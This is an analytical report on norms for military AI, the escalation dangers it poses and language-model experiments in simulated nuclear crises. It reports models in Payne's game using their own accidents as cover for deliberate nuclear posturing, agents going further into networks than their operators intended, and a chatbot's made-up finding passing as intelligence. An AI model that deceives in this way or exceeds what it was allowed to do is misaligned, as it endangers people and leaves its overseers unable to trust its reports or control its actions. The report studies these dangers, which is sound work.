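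The model's numbers concern a technology that does not yet exist, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary military software. The more an accident would hurt the state that caused it, the less its situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Removing the officer from a response that could start a nuclear war is probably closer to an assurance game. A program that finds tanks in satellite images faster is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because its owner gets most of the benefit while most of its mistakes harm other people. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models handle such conflicts, similarly treats talks on autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a type of assurance game.

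Brekelmans may have used the term "prisoner's dilemma" loosely. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (2026), his speech to the summit, he said that "everything starts with trust", including trust between states. Players need trust in an assurance game, but it does not help them in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Governments play repeatedly, though. Jervis points out that cooperation can make sense in a prisoner's dilemma if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, because each can punish the other for defecting. But a state can only punish defections it notices, and a rival might remove its officer with a software update that nobody outside sees.

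Planners can also misjudge which game they are in. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo favoured building after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but it left out the case in which neither did.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of cooperation between states. A real government has more than two options. It could, for example, keep the officer but allow only ten seconds for a decision. It may also have several rivals. And if mutual automation were dangerous enough, a state might choose restraint even if its rival automated, while hoping that the rival would give way first, a situation game theorists call chicken. The numbers are useful mainly for seeing what different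 measures could change.

### What norms, information and safeguards can change

**Technical safeguards** reduce the danger to a state that restrains when its rival does not. With protected command posts, spare communication links and mobile launchers, a state could survive a first strike and still leave the decision to an officer. Suppose these measures raise the payoff for restraining alone in the assurance game from 0 to 1. Restraint is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and the value of p above which it is the better choice falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The state that thought its rival 60% likely to restrain now leaves the decision to an officer, because restraint is worth 2.8 and automating 2.6.

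Jervis explains that a state that would remain secure even if its rival cheated can wait to see what the rival does and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. It can also put safeguards in place without an agreement, so they work even against rivals that have not endorsed any norms. But leaders act on how vulnerable they feel. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

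The same safeguards would not solve the prisoner's dilemma. Even with a payoff of 1 for restraining alone, A would still gain a point by automating if B restrained, and would do equally well either way if B automated.

**Information** changes only what each side expects the other to do. Published doctrine, an exercise A watched or the way B handled a real false alarm might raise A's estimate that B will show restraint from 60% to 70%. Restraint would then be worth 2.8 to A and automating 2.7, so A would keep its officer. Bad news would lower the estimate and make automating more attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma, information doesn't change A's choice, because automating is better for A whatever B does.

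One way norms could work is by exposing states that automate to a penalty, such as criticism at home or from allies. A penalty of half a point would lower the threshold in the assurance game to 1/2, as much as the safeguards did. In the prisoner's dilemma, any penalty above one point would make restraint the better choice. But a state may face almost no penalty if it has not endorsed the norm and nobody can inspect its software.

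Norms could also make each side more confident that the other will show restraint, but a promise is weak evidence. In the assurance game, a state has a reason to promise restraint even if it secretly plans to automate, because it then gets 3 if its rival shows restraint and 2 if its rival automates. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Endorsement should therefore reassure a rival only slightly unless the endorser also does something that would be wasteful if it planned to automate, such as training many more officers to review warnings.

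A norm can still settle what counts as restraint. If state A counts an officer with ten seconds to decide as a human check and its rival, state B, does not, B may automate because it believes A already has. A shared definition could prevent that mistake even if the two states did not trust each other much.

A norm that persuaded only one side could leave that side worse off. If A restrains and B automates, A gets 0, its worst result in either game. The strongest argument against relying on a framework that a rival has not accepted is that a state following it would restrain itself where restraint may harm it most. This is less of a worry if A's own safeguards are good. A's officer can also still stop a war that A's own false alarm would have started, so a payoff of 0 may be too pessimistic.

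### How a norm might reach a state that has not endorsed it

In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed the best-known account of how norms spread. First, committed individuals and groups persuade some governments to adopt a norm. If enough governments do, others follow quickly, partly because they want to look legitimate, belong to the group and be well thought of. Eventually people take the norm for granted. They found that this rapid spread rarely begins before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and many norms never reach that point.

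By July, 45 states had endorsed the 2026 summit document, well short of a third of the UN's members (about 64), though the 2024 Blueprint came close. It also matters which states endorse. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France, which both produced landmines, helped the landmine ban considerably by backing it in 1997. Both have also endorsed the 2026 document, but if its purpose is to steady relations between the United States, China and Russia, the critical states are those three, and they have not endorsed it.

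Petrova, who studied the early spread of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that when campaigners and leading states actively promote a norm, it can take off because great powers oppose it.

Such a norm could affect the states that reject it through stigma. Finnemore and Sikkink noticed that the United States kept explaining why it still needed landmines in South Korea, which it would not have done if nobody had thought mines were wrong. Similarly, the American and Chinese governments reject the latest text on military AI but insist that their own use is responsible, which suggests that they care about their reputations. But a government can protect its reputation with words alone if outsiders cannot see how its systems work.

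Allies may pass on norms through everyday military work. In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, Stokes, Scharre and Wallin argue that American allies need AI that works with American systems. They suggest common technical standards, shared testing methods and similar policies on AI in weapons. An American officer who plans an operation with British and French colleagues might then follow much of what the Political Declaration recommends, whatever Washington's view of the Declaration. Norms are much less likely to spread this way to China or Russia, which are outside these alliances. Closer cooperation among allies could even increase their suspicion that "responsible use" is a Western project.

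Armies could also spread norms through the software they buy. An army buying targeting software can require test results, a record of every recommendation the system makes and a way to switch it off. If enough customers ask for these features, the supplier may build them into every version it sells. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that UN representatives at A Coruña approved work on a list of voluntary measures for AI companies that supply armed forces.

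Exporters can also attach conditions to sales. France, for example, has endorsed the 2026 document and is a major supplier to India, which has not endorsed it. Conditions are much harder to impose on China or Russia, which make most of their own weapons and face Western export restrictions. Pakistan has endorsed the document and buys most of its imported arms from China, so it could in theory demand safeguards from Chinese manufacturers, but it probably has little bargaining power.

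### Landmines and cluster munitions

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty shows how far a norm can spread without the strongest militaries. It now has 162 members. The 35 states outside it include China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 157 members say they have no stocks left, and that 94 countries have destroyed all of theirs, more than 55 million mines in total.

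The treaty has apparently changed the behaviour of non-members too, including the United States, as Bower finds in *Norms without the Great Powers*. American policy is consistent with this for at least some years, since both the Obama and Biden administrations limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. A review of Bower's book in E-International Relations adds that several non-members support an eventual complete ban, but that others use alternative legal arrangements to avoid one. The UN landmine protocol that India praised in 2026 could serve that purpose, because it restricts mines without banning them.

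The evidence from recent wars is less encouraging. Human Rights Watch names Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as non-members that used anti-personnel mines in the period covered by the 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly report by campaigners for the ban. Most of the 35 non-members are therefore not known to have used any, but this is only weak evidence of the norm's influence because many of them were not at war. The Biden administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 the Trump administration lifted earlier limits on the use of such mines. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, American forces may also have scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026.

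Five members, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, left the treaty in 2025 and early 2026, the first withdrawals in its history. They cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland intends to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine is still a member but is producing mines and using them against Russia, which the treaty prohibits even in wartime.

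These countries faced the lone restrainer's problem. They had given up a weapon that Russia was using on a huge scale next door, and they decided that the disadvantage was too great. The norm had held for more than 25 years, and it failed first among the states closest to a powerful rival that had never accepted it. But the threat from Russia was not the only factor, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty.

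The record on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, is similar. The 2008 ban has 112 members, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of them since governments adopted the treaty. Five non-members, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Russia says they are lawful and that humanitarian problems come from using them improperly, which is much the same argument it makes about military AI.

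For some years the stigma also seemed to affect manufacturers. The last American producer, Textron, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, after political opposition made foreign sales hard to approve, and in 2020 Israel said its last known manufacturer had stopped. But demand has since returned, and The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports new Israeli production, including under a three-year contract with the United States.

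Military AI differs from landmines and cluster munitions in ways that make a norm weaker. A mine or an unexploded bomblet is a physical object that investigators can find and photograph, often with a victim nearby. If an army removes an officer from a chain of approval, outsiders may see no sign of it until something goes wrong. The bans on mines and cluster munitions are also legally binding and simply forbid members to use the weapon, while the frameworks on military AI are neither binding nor simple.

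A landmine ban also differs in its benefits, because every country that gives up mines protects some civilians even if its neighbours keep theirs. Human checks against a runaway crisis protect each side much less if the other has removed its own. A norm meant to calm a rivalry between great powers therefore mostly cannot succeed without them, although a landmine ban can succeed in part.

### Nuclear tests and cyberattacks

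The informal halt to nuclear testing has held better. The 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear explosions has never entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet as of 2025, the last confirmed tests were in 1992 for the United States, 1990 for Russia (then the Soviet Union) and 1996 for China. India and Pakistan never signed, but both stopped after their tests in 1998. Between then and 2025, only North Korea is known to have tested.

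The great powers accepted this norm to some extent when they signed the treaty, although it seems to restrain them without binding them. They could also stop testing fairly easily because they had data from many earlier tests and could use computer simulations. A worldwide network of sensors can detect the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion, so each side can be fairly sure whether the other has tested.

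Even this halt is fragile, because suspicion of a rival can put the norm in doubt. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

Nuclear testing is very different from software, because a state could train an AI model or change a drone's attack rules without producing any signal that a distant sensor could detect. One lesson from testing may still apply to AI, which is that states find it easier to give something up when they have another way to do the job.

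The UN's norms on cyberattacks are much closer to the case of AI, because they concern software that states develop and use in secret. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. One is that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report.

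That December, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to US energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it.

The strongest militaries had accepted the UN cyber norms, but that was not enough to stop the attacks. The attackers could hope to stay hidden, and proving responsibility took years. The norms did give governments agreed terms for accusing one another, and the same UN process led to practical measures such as the directory of contacts for cyber incidents. The norms may also have prevented some attacks, though nobody can know how many. The cyber record suggests that American or Chinese endorsement should not be the main goal for military AI, because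 endorsement might change little if outsiders could not see what endorsers did.

### Can middle powers carry the norms?

Middle powers, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, have some diplomatic and military weight but much less than the United States or China. Horowitz and Kahn argue that such countries should continue without worrying too much about whether the great powers take part. The summits could help governments new to military AI learn to test it and train people to use it. RSIS also thinks middle powers can keep the process going.

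The landmine ban is a precedent, since Canada and other mid-sized countries pushed it through with campaigners' help and without American, Russian or Chinese support. Middle powers also have their own AI accidents to prevent. If Pakistan tested its systems more thoroughly, a malfunction on the border with India would be less likely, whether or not India endorsed the norm.

Some middle powers have economic leverage too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI systems use. But if these countries used sales as leverage, China would see the kind of "man-made barriers" it already complains about. This pressure might reduce China's access to chips while making China even less likely to endorse the norm.

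Support from middle powers is less solid than it was for the landmine ban. Several people at A Coruña told Reuters that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, Dawn reported. Horowitz and Kahn also think it is hard for countries to commit to principles that the great powers might oppose. Many American allies joined the landmine ban in 1997 against Washington's wishes, but they may be less willing to defy it now that they are less sure of American protection.

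Support has weakened for other reasons besides the United States. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. RSIS adds that states are wary of paying for new permanent bodies. Middle powers could keep more endorsers by making the text vaguer, but it would then give armed forces less guidance.

Even if forty-five governments promised to keep officers in their own chains of command, the United States and China would not gain the assurance they lack about each other's conduct. Middle powers can still reduce their own accidents and influence the companies that sell to them. They can also work out in practice what a human check requires, such as how many seconds an officer needs and what information should be on the screen. The United States and China could later use those results in their own agreement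 without endorsing the framework that produced them.

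## How could military AI cause an escalation that neither side wants?

Military AI could turn a dispute into a war that neither government wants. Two sides' automated systems could provoke each other, a malfunction could look like an attack, or an officer could act on false information from a machine. AI could also leave leaders less time to decide, or lead a commander to strike something the enemy needs for its nuclear forces. In most of these cases, people would still make the final decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, sees growing agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) is subtitled "It's Even More Complicated Than You Think", which suggests that this agreement does not settle the matter. Even when a person makes the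 final decision, they may be relying on bad information.

No known war has started this way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or escalate a conflict. The evidence consists of accidents with older technology, experiments with language models and one reported near miss, so several of the sequences below are hypothetical.

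### Machines that provoke each other

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology textbook about flies. One program kept its price just below the other's, at 0.9983 times as much. The other kept its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule was sensible enough on its own, but together they raised both prices by about 27% with each round of adjustments, and the book reached more than $23 million before a person stepped in.

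Military systems could get into a similar loop. Suppose two navies send uncrewed boats into the same strait. State A's boats switch on their targeting radar when a foreign vessel comes within two kilometres. State B's boats jam any targeting radar that points at them. A's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires. All this could take a few seconds, and the officers on shore would learn about it afterwards. Neither navy programmed its boats to start a fight, and each could have tested its own software thoroughly without finding the problem, because it appears only when the two systems interact.

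Stock markets have faced a similar problem. In May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses in the trading of any share whose price moves too fast. Two opposing navies have no regulator that can pause them both at once. Either navy could program its own boats to pause, but those boats would probably be sunk if the other side kept firing.

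Losing a few uncrewed boats need not lead to war, but the clash could escalate if each government mistakenly believes the other ordered it and responds accordingly.

### A malfunction that looks like an attack

In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Nobody was hurt, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India admitted the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. An inquiry later found that officers had not followed procedure, and the government dismissed three of them.

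The missile had nothing to do with AI, but the episode shows how limited a rival's information can be. Pakistan could see where the missile came from and where it landed, but not why it was fired. A single missile in peacetime was fairly easy to treat as a mistake, but several during a border crisis would have been much harder to dismiss. AI could also delay an explanation, because engineers may need days to work out why a system that learned its behaviour from data did something unexpected. Even an honest government could then have no convincing explanation to give its rival in the first hour.

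In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one. Only that player knew the change was an accident, so opponents could not tell it from a deliberate move. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Some players tried to exploit their own accidents. One reasoned that an accident might serve as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, since the other side would see both as one strategy. Real governments could reason the same way, which gives their rivals grounds to doubt any claim that an attack was a mistake.

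### Why most alarms are false

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given hour is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without one. Over ten million hours, it would detect about 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

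As a formula, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098.

One attack in 100,000 hours is about one every 11 years. Nuclear attacks are presumably much rarer, so an even smaller share of alarms would be real. The table shows what happens if one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

| Change | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
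| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| The system gives a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| A second, independent system with the same accuracy also raises an alarm | 91% |
| In a crisis, the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 per hour | 50% |

Better detection barely helps, because missed attacks were not the main problem. A second system helps a great deal, but only if it is independent of the first. If both systems use the same satellite images, or the same AI model interprets the data for both, they may make the same mistake, and the second alarm then adds little. The last row shows why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis. Officers have good reason to take an alarm more seriously when an attack is more likely, but if they overestimate the threat, they will also trust the alarm too much.

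The best-known false alarm happened on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations were very tense, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

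Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. In effect, he was considering how likely such an attack was before the warning and looking for an independent source. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because real missiles would have taken some minutes to come into the radars' view. Petrov also said he had been far from certain.

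It is unclear how close the incident came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have concluded without him that the alarm was false. But he doubted the alarm partly because the system was new and unreliable. An officer whose AI system had been right for ten years would find it much harder to overrule.

### Over-trust in machines

That officer might trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew was formally in control, but had only about a minute to decide whether to fire and little independent information with which to question the classification.

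The bias varies with how much people know about AI. In a 2024 experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so officers may behave differently. If the pattern holds for officers too, armed forces that are handing out AI tools quickly will have many people at the stage where over-trust is most likely.

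### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN published the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), and the later accounts all trace back to that article.

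The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the fullest account. An analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details of the ship's cargo list. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, and sent it out. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found the mistake and called off the operation.

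CNN had four anonymous sources. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, two of them described the preparations to board, and others confirmed that aircraft were flying. Nobody has published the name of the ship or the exact date. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, which AI tool the analyst had used, or whether the tool was a commercial product.

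The US government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. A defence official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to rigorous verification (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter relies on public reporting, so it is not a second source, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures. No findings from an investigation appear to be public.

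The claim that the false report "almost started a war" is the best-known part of the story and the least well supported. It was the opinion of one source who spoke to CNN, but War on the Rocks, an American website on defence policy, has since repeated it as fact. The false report and the cancelled operation probably happened roughly as CNN described them, but it is unknown whether a war was near. The Chinese crew might have let the Americans search the ship, and Beijing might have limited itself to protests.

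American intelligence has made a very similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks until the two governments agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found none of the chemicals. The dispute caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting. It lasted more than a month, which left time for diplomacy.

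AI probably made the 2026 mistake faster and harder to notice. When the analyst used AI a second time, it added no new evidence but made a chatbot's guess look like a normal intelligence report, which officers are used to trusting. Sources quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* said that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. One said that the invented finding was not an isolated case. Supporters of human oversight can point out that people checked the report before anyone boarded the ship, though critics can reply that the check came very late.

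### Less time to decide

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Detecting the launch and telling the president may leave only a few minutes to decide how to respond. AI could lengthen that time by interpreting sensor data sooner, but it could also shorten it by making the other side's attack faster.

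Suppose State A fields software that can find mobile nuclear missile launchers in minutes, a task that used to take its analysts hours. State B now fears losing its launchers before its leaders can respond, so it orders the launch crews to fire on the first warning of an attack, without waiting for an explosion to confirm it. If B's warning system is like the one in the example above, about 99% of its alarms are false. A wanted only to find targets better, but it has made itself more likely to suffer a nuclear attack by mistake.

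Both the United States and China want AI to make their armed forces faster. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a plan to adopt AI more quickly across the armed forces, including tools for personnel at all classification levels. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 for command, surveillance and targeting equipment, and found that it was pursuing AI for these purposes. The military may not have acquired what it requested. Liao told VOA that China hopes to gain an advantage by deciding faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

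### Conventional and cyber attacks on nuclear systems

A conventional attack on a system that also serves nuclear forces can look like the start of a nuclear strike. In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone reportedly damaged a radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, part of the country's system for detecting nuclear missiles. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not automatically lead to disaster. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a nuclear attack to follow. It might have judged the same damage differently if American forces had caused it.

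AI makes this mistake more likely when software processes targets faster than people can study them. A database might list a radar as part of the enemy's air defences, while a separate note explains that it also watches for nuclear missiles. The program ranks the radar highly, and the officer approves the strike without seeing the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports a similar case in Iran, in which the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. It remains unclear whether commanders had started an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

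The target of a cyber operation may be unable to tell what the intruder intends. Suppose state A sends an AI agent into state B's military network to look for war plans, and the same network carries orders to missile crews. B finds the agent during a crisis. Spying can look the same as preparing to block a launch order, so B moves its missiles out of their bases to protect them. A detects the movement by satellite and puts its own forces on alert. An autonomous agent may also go further into the network than its operators intended, as agents have done in tests.

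### Experiments with language models

Since 2024, several teams have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. Rivera et al. and Lamparth et al. published the best-known early experiments that year, and Payne's study followed in February 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), published that August, is the largest test so far.

| Study | Models | Size | What counted as escalation | Human comparison |
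|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues (2024) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a GPT-4 version without safety training, Claude 2, Llama 2 | Ten runs per model of each of three scenarios | A score based on 27 possible actions, from negotiations to nuclear attack | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues (2024) | OpenAI models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Repeated runs of one US-China crisis | More aggressive military choices, with no nuclear options | More than 200 national security experts |
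| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games with 329 turns | Higher steps on a 30-step ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models from American and Chinese developers | 380,560 answers to 9,514 prompts | Choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use | None |

In the first experiment, the same model controlled all eight invented countries as they interacted over a number of turns. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races and, in rare cases, went on to deploy nuclear weapons.

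Only Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people. Payne says their study showed that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Jensen and colleagues write only that models can be more aggressive. This weaker claim is closer to the original study, which also found considerable agreement between the models and the experts. The models' choices changed with details of the scenario but hardly at all with the personalities of the people they were supposed to represent, although a team of pacifists would presumably behave differently from a team of hawks.

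In Payne's more elaborate game, two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, faced crises such as a dispute over resources or the fear of a first strike. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear move into the maximum one.

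None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but never went further than returning to the starting position. Nuclear threats also worked badly, since the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On Payne's scale, using tactical nuclear weapons scores 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The median of GPT-5.2's highest moves was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it very restrained. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

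Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice on single situations rather than in a running game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers gave every model each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%.

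The answers also varied, with all five runs matching on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Two staff officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore easily get different advice, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

### How much do these experiments show?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The player that chose the higher step on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. Making concessions would usually have meant losing, which may partly explain why no model made any. But the rules cannot fully explain their play, since the models behaved very differently from one another under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

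The language and framing of a prompt also affect the results. In the game described in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented countries compete for a resource. Only one has nuclear weapons, and it wins at once if it launches them. Some models recommend a launch far less often when made to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, yet all nine models tested take part when the same decision is presented as a move in an academic game. This makes it hard to say that a model has a fixed tendency to escalate. It also means that a military that tested its system in one language or with one style of question could get different advice in another.

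Unlike a real government, the simulations also have no advisers, lawyers or generals who can disagree, and no leaders who fear for their families. As Payne points out, nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The experiments are more relevant to a model that drafts options for a commander, but its effect depends on whether the commander accepts them, and none of these studies measured that in a real headquarters. AI companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

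The four experiments show that a language model's advice in a crisis can change with the deadline or the wording, or when the model is simply asked again, which is a good reason not to rely on it without an independent check. They do not show that language models are generally more warlike than people, because only one compared the two directly, and it used models that are now old.

### Could AI make crises calmer?

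AI could also reduce some of these dangers. People misread their rivals without AI, as the *Yinhe* case shows, and they get tired, frightened and angry. A program that compared satellite images, radar data and intercepted messages could detect when an alarm did not fit the other evidence. Software trained on many images of sunlit clouds might have screened out the false launch warnings in 1983. A tenfold reduction in false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1% to 9%, and officers would have to make Petrov's decision nearly 90% less often.

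Better information could also help a leader wait. If a state can see that its rival's bombers are still parked and its submarines are still in port, it has less reason to fear a surprise attack. Language models' assessments are also sometimes measured. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models with questions about the war with Iran. After damage to the Natanz nuclear facility in March, the models tended to rate the use of nuclear weapons as highly unlikely and threats as much more plausible. One Gemini model, however, went too far in treating the war as likely to make Iran leave its non-proliferation commitments. In one of Payne's games, Claude's reasoning included the possibility that each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated.

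These benefits are plausible, but there is less evidence for them than for the errors. AI is also likely to be weakest in situations unlike its training data, such as a nuclear attack. The Soviet satellites failed in conditions their designers had not foreseen, and new software will have unforeseen weaknesses too.

Whether faster warning reduces the risk of escalation depends largely on how armed forces use the extra time. If AI identifies a suspicious launch two minutes earlier, the officer can use those minutes to consult another source, which lowers the risk, but the gain disappears if planners demand a decision two minutes earlier. More accurate information can also frighten the other side. Software that confirms that a rival's missile launchers are in their bases reassures its owner, but the rival will worry that the same software could help destroy the launchers.

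### Which dangers do rivals share?

Rivals have the most reason to cooperate on errors that benefit neither of them. These include false alarms in nuclear warning systems, malfunctions that look like attacks, invented intelligence, and clashes between automated systems. If a Chinese warning system mistakes a cloud for an American missile, Americans may die no matter how good their own systems are.

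Chinese experts recognise many of these dangers. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that they worry about AI weakening nuclear deterrence, intensifying escalation and leading to the misuse of nuclear weapons. Engineers at the institute that designed China's J-20 fighter warned in June 2026 that AI models make up aircraft specifications and get radar data wrong, according to MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. A Chinese analyst could therefore produce a false report about an American ship, much as the American analyst did about a Chinese one.

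Shorter decision time is only partly a shared problem, because each side also gains an advantage in battle by being faster. The same is true of software that finds missile launchers.

The two sides also have both shared and conflicting interests over attacks on nuclear command. Neither wants the other to mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear war. But an attacker can't deliberately avoid a network that carries nuclear orders without knowing which network that is, and a government that identified it would also be telling its enemy what to attack. Some governments may prefer to leave it unclear which networks carry nuclear orders, hoping the uncertainty will protect their conventional forces too.

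Each side could decide on its own to require confirmation from a second, independent source before acting on an alarm. It could also tell its rival quickly when one of its own systems malfunctions, but this works only if the rival believes the message. That is hard because a deliberate attacker would have good reason to send the same message.

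## What have nuclear powers agreed about AI and nuclear weapons?

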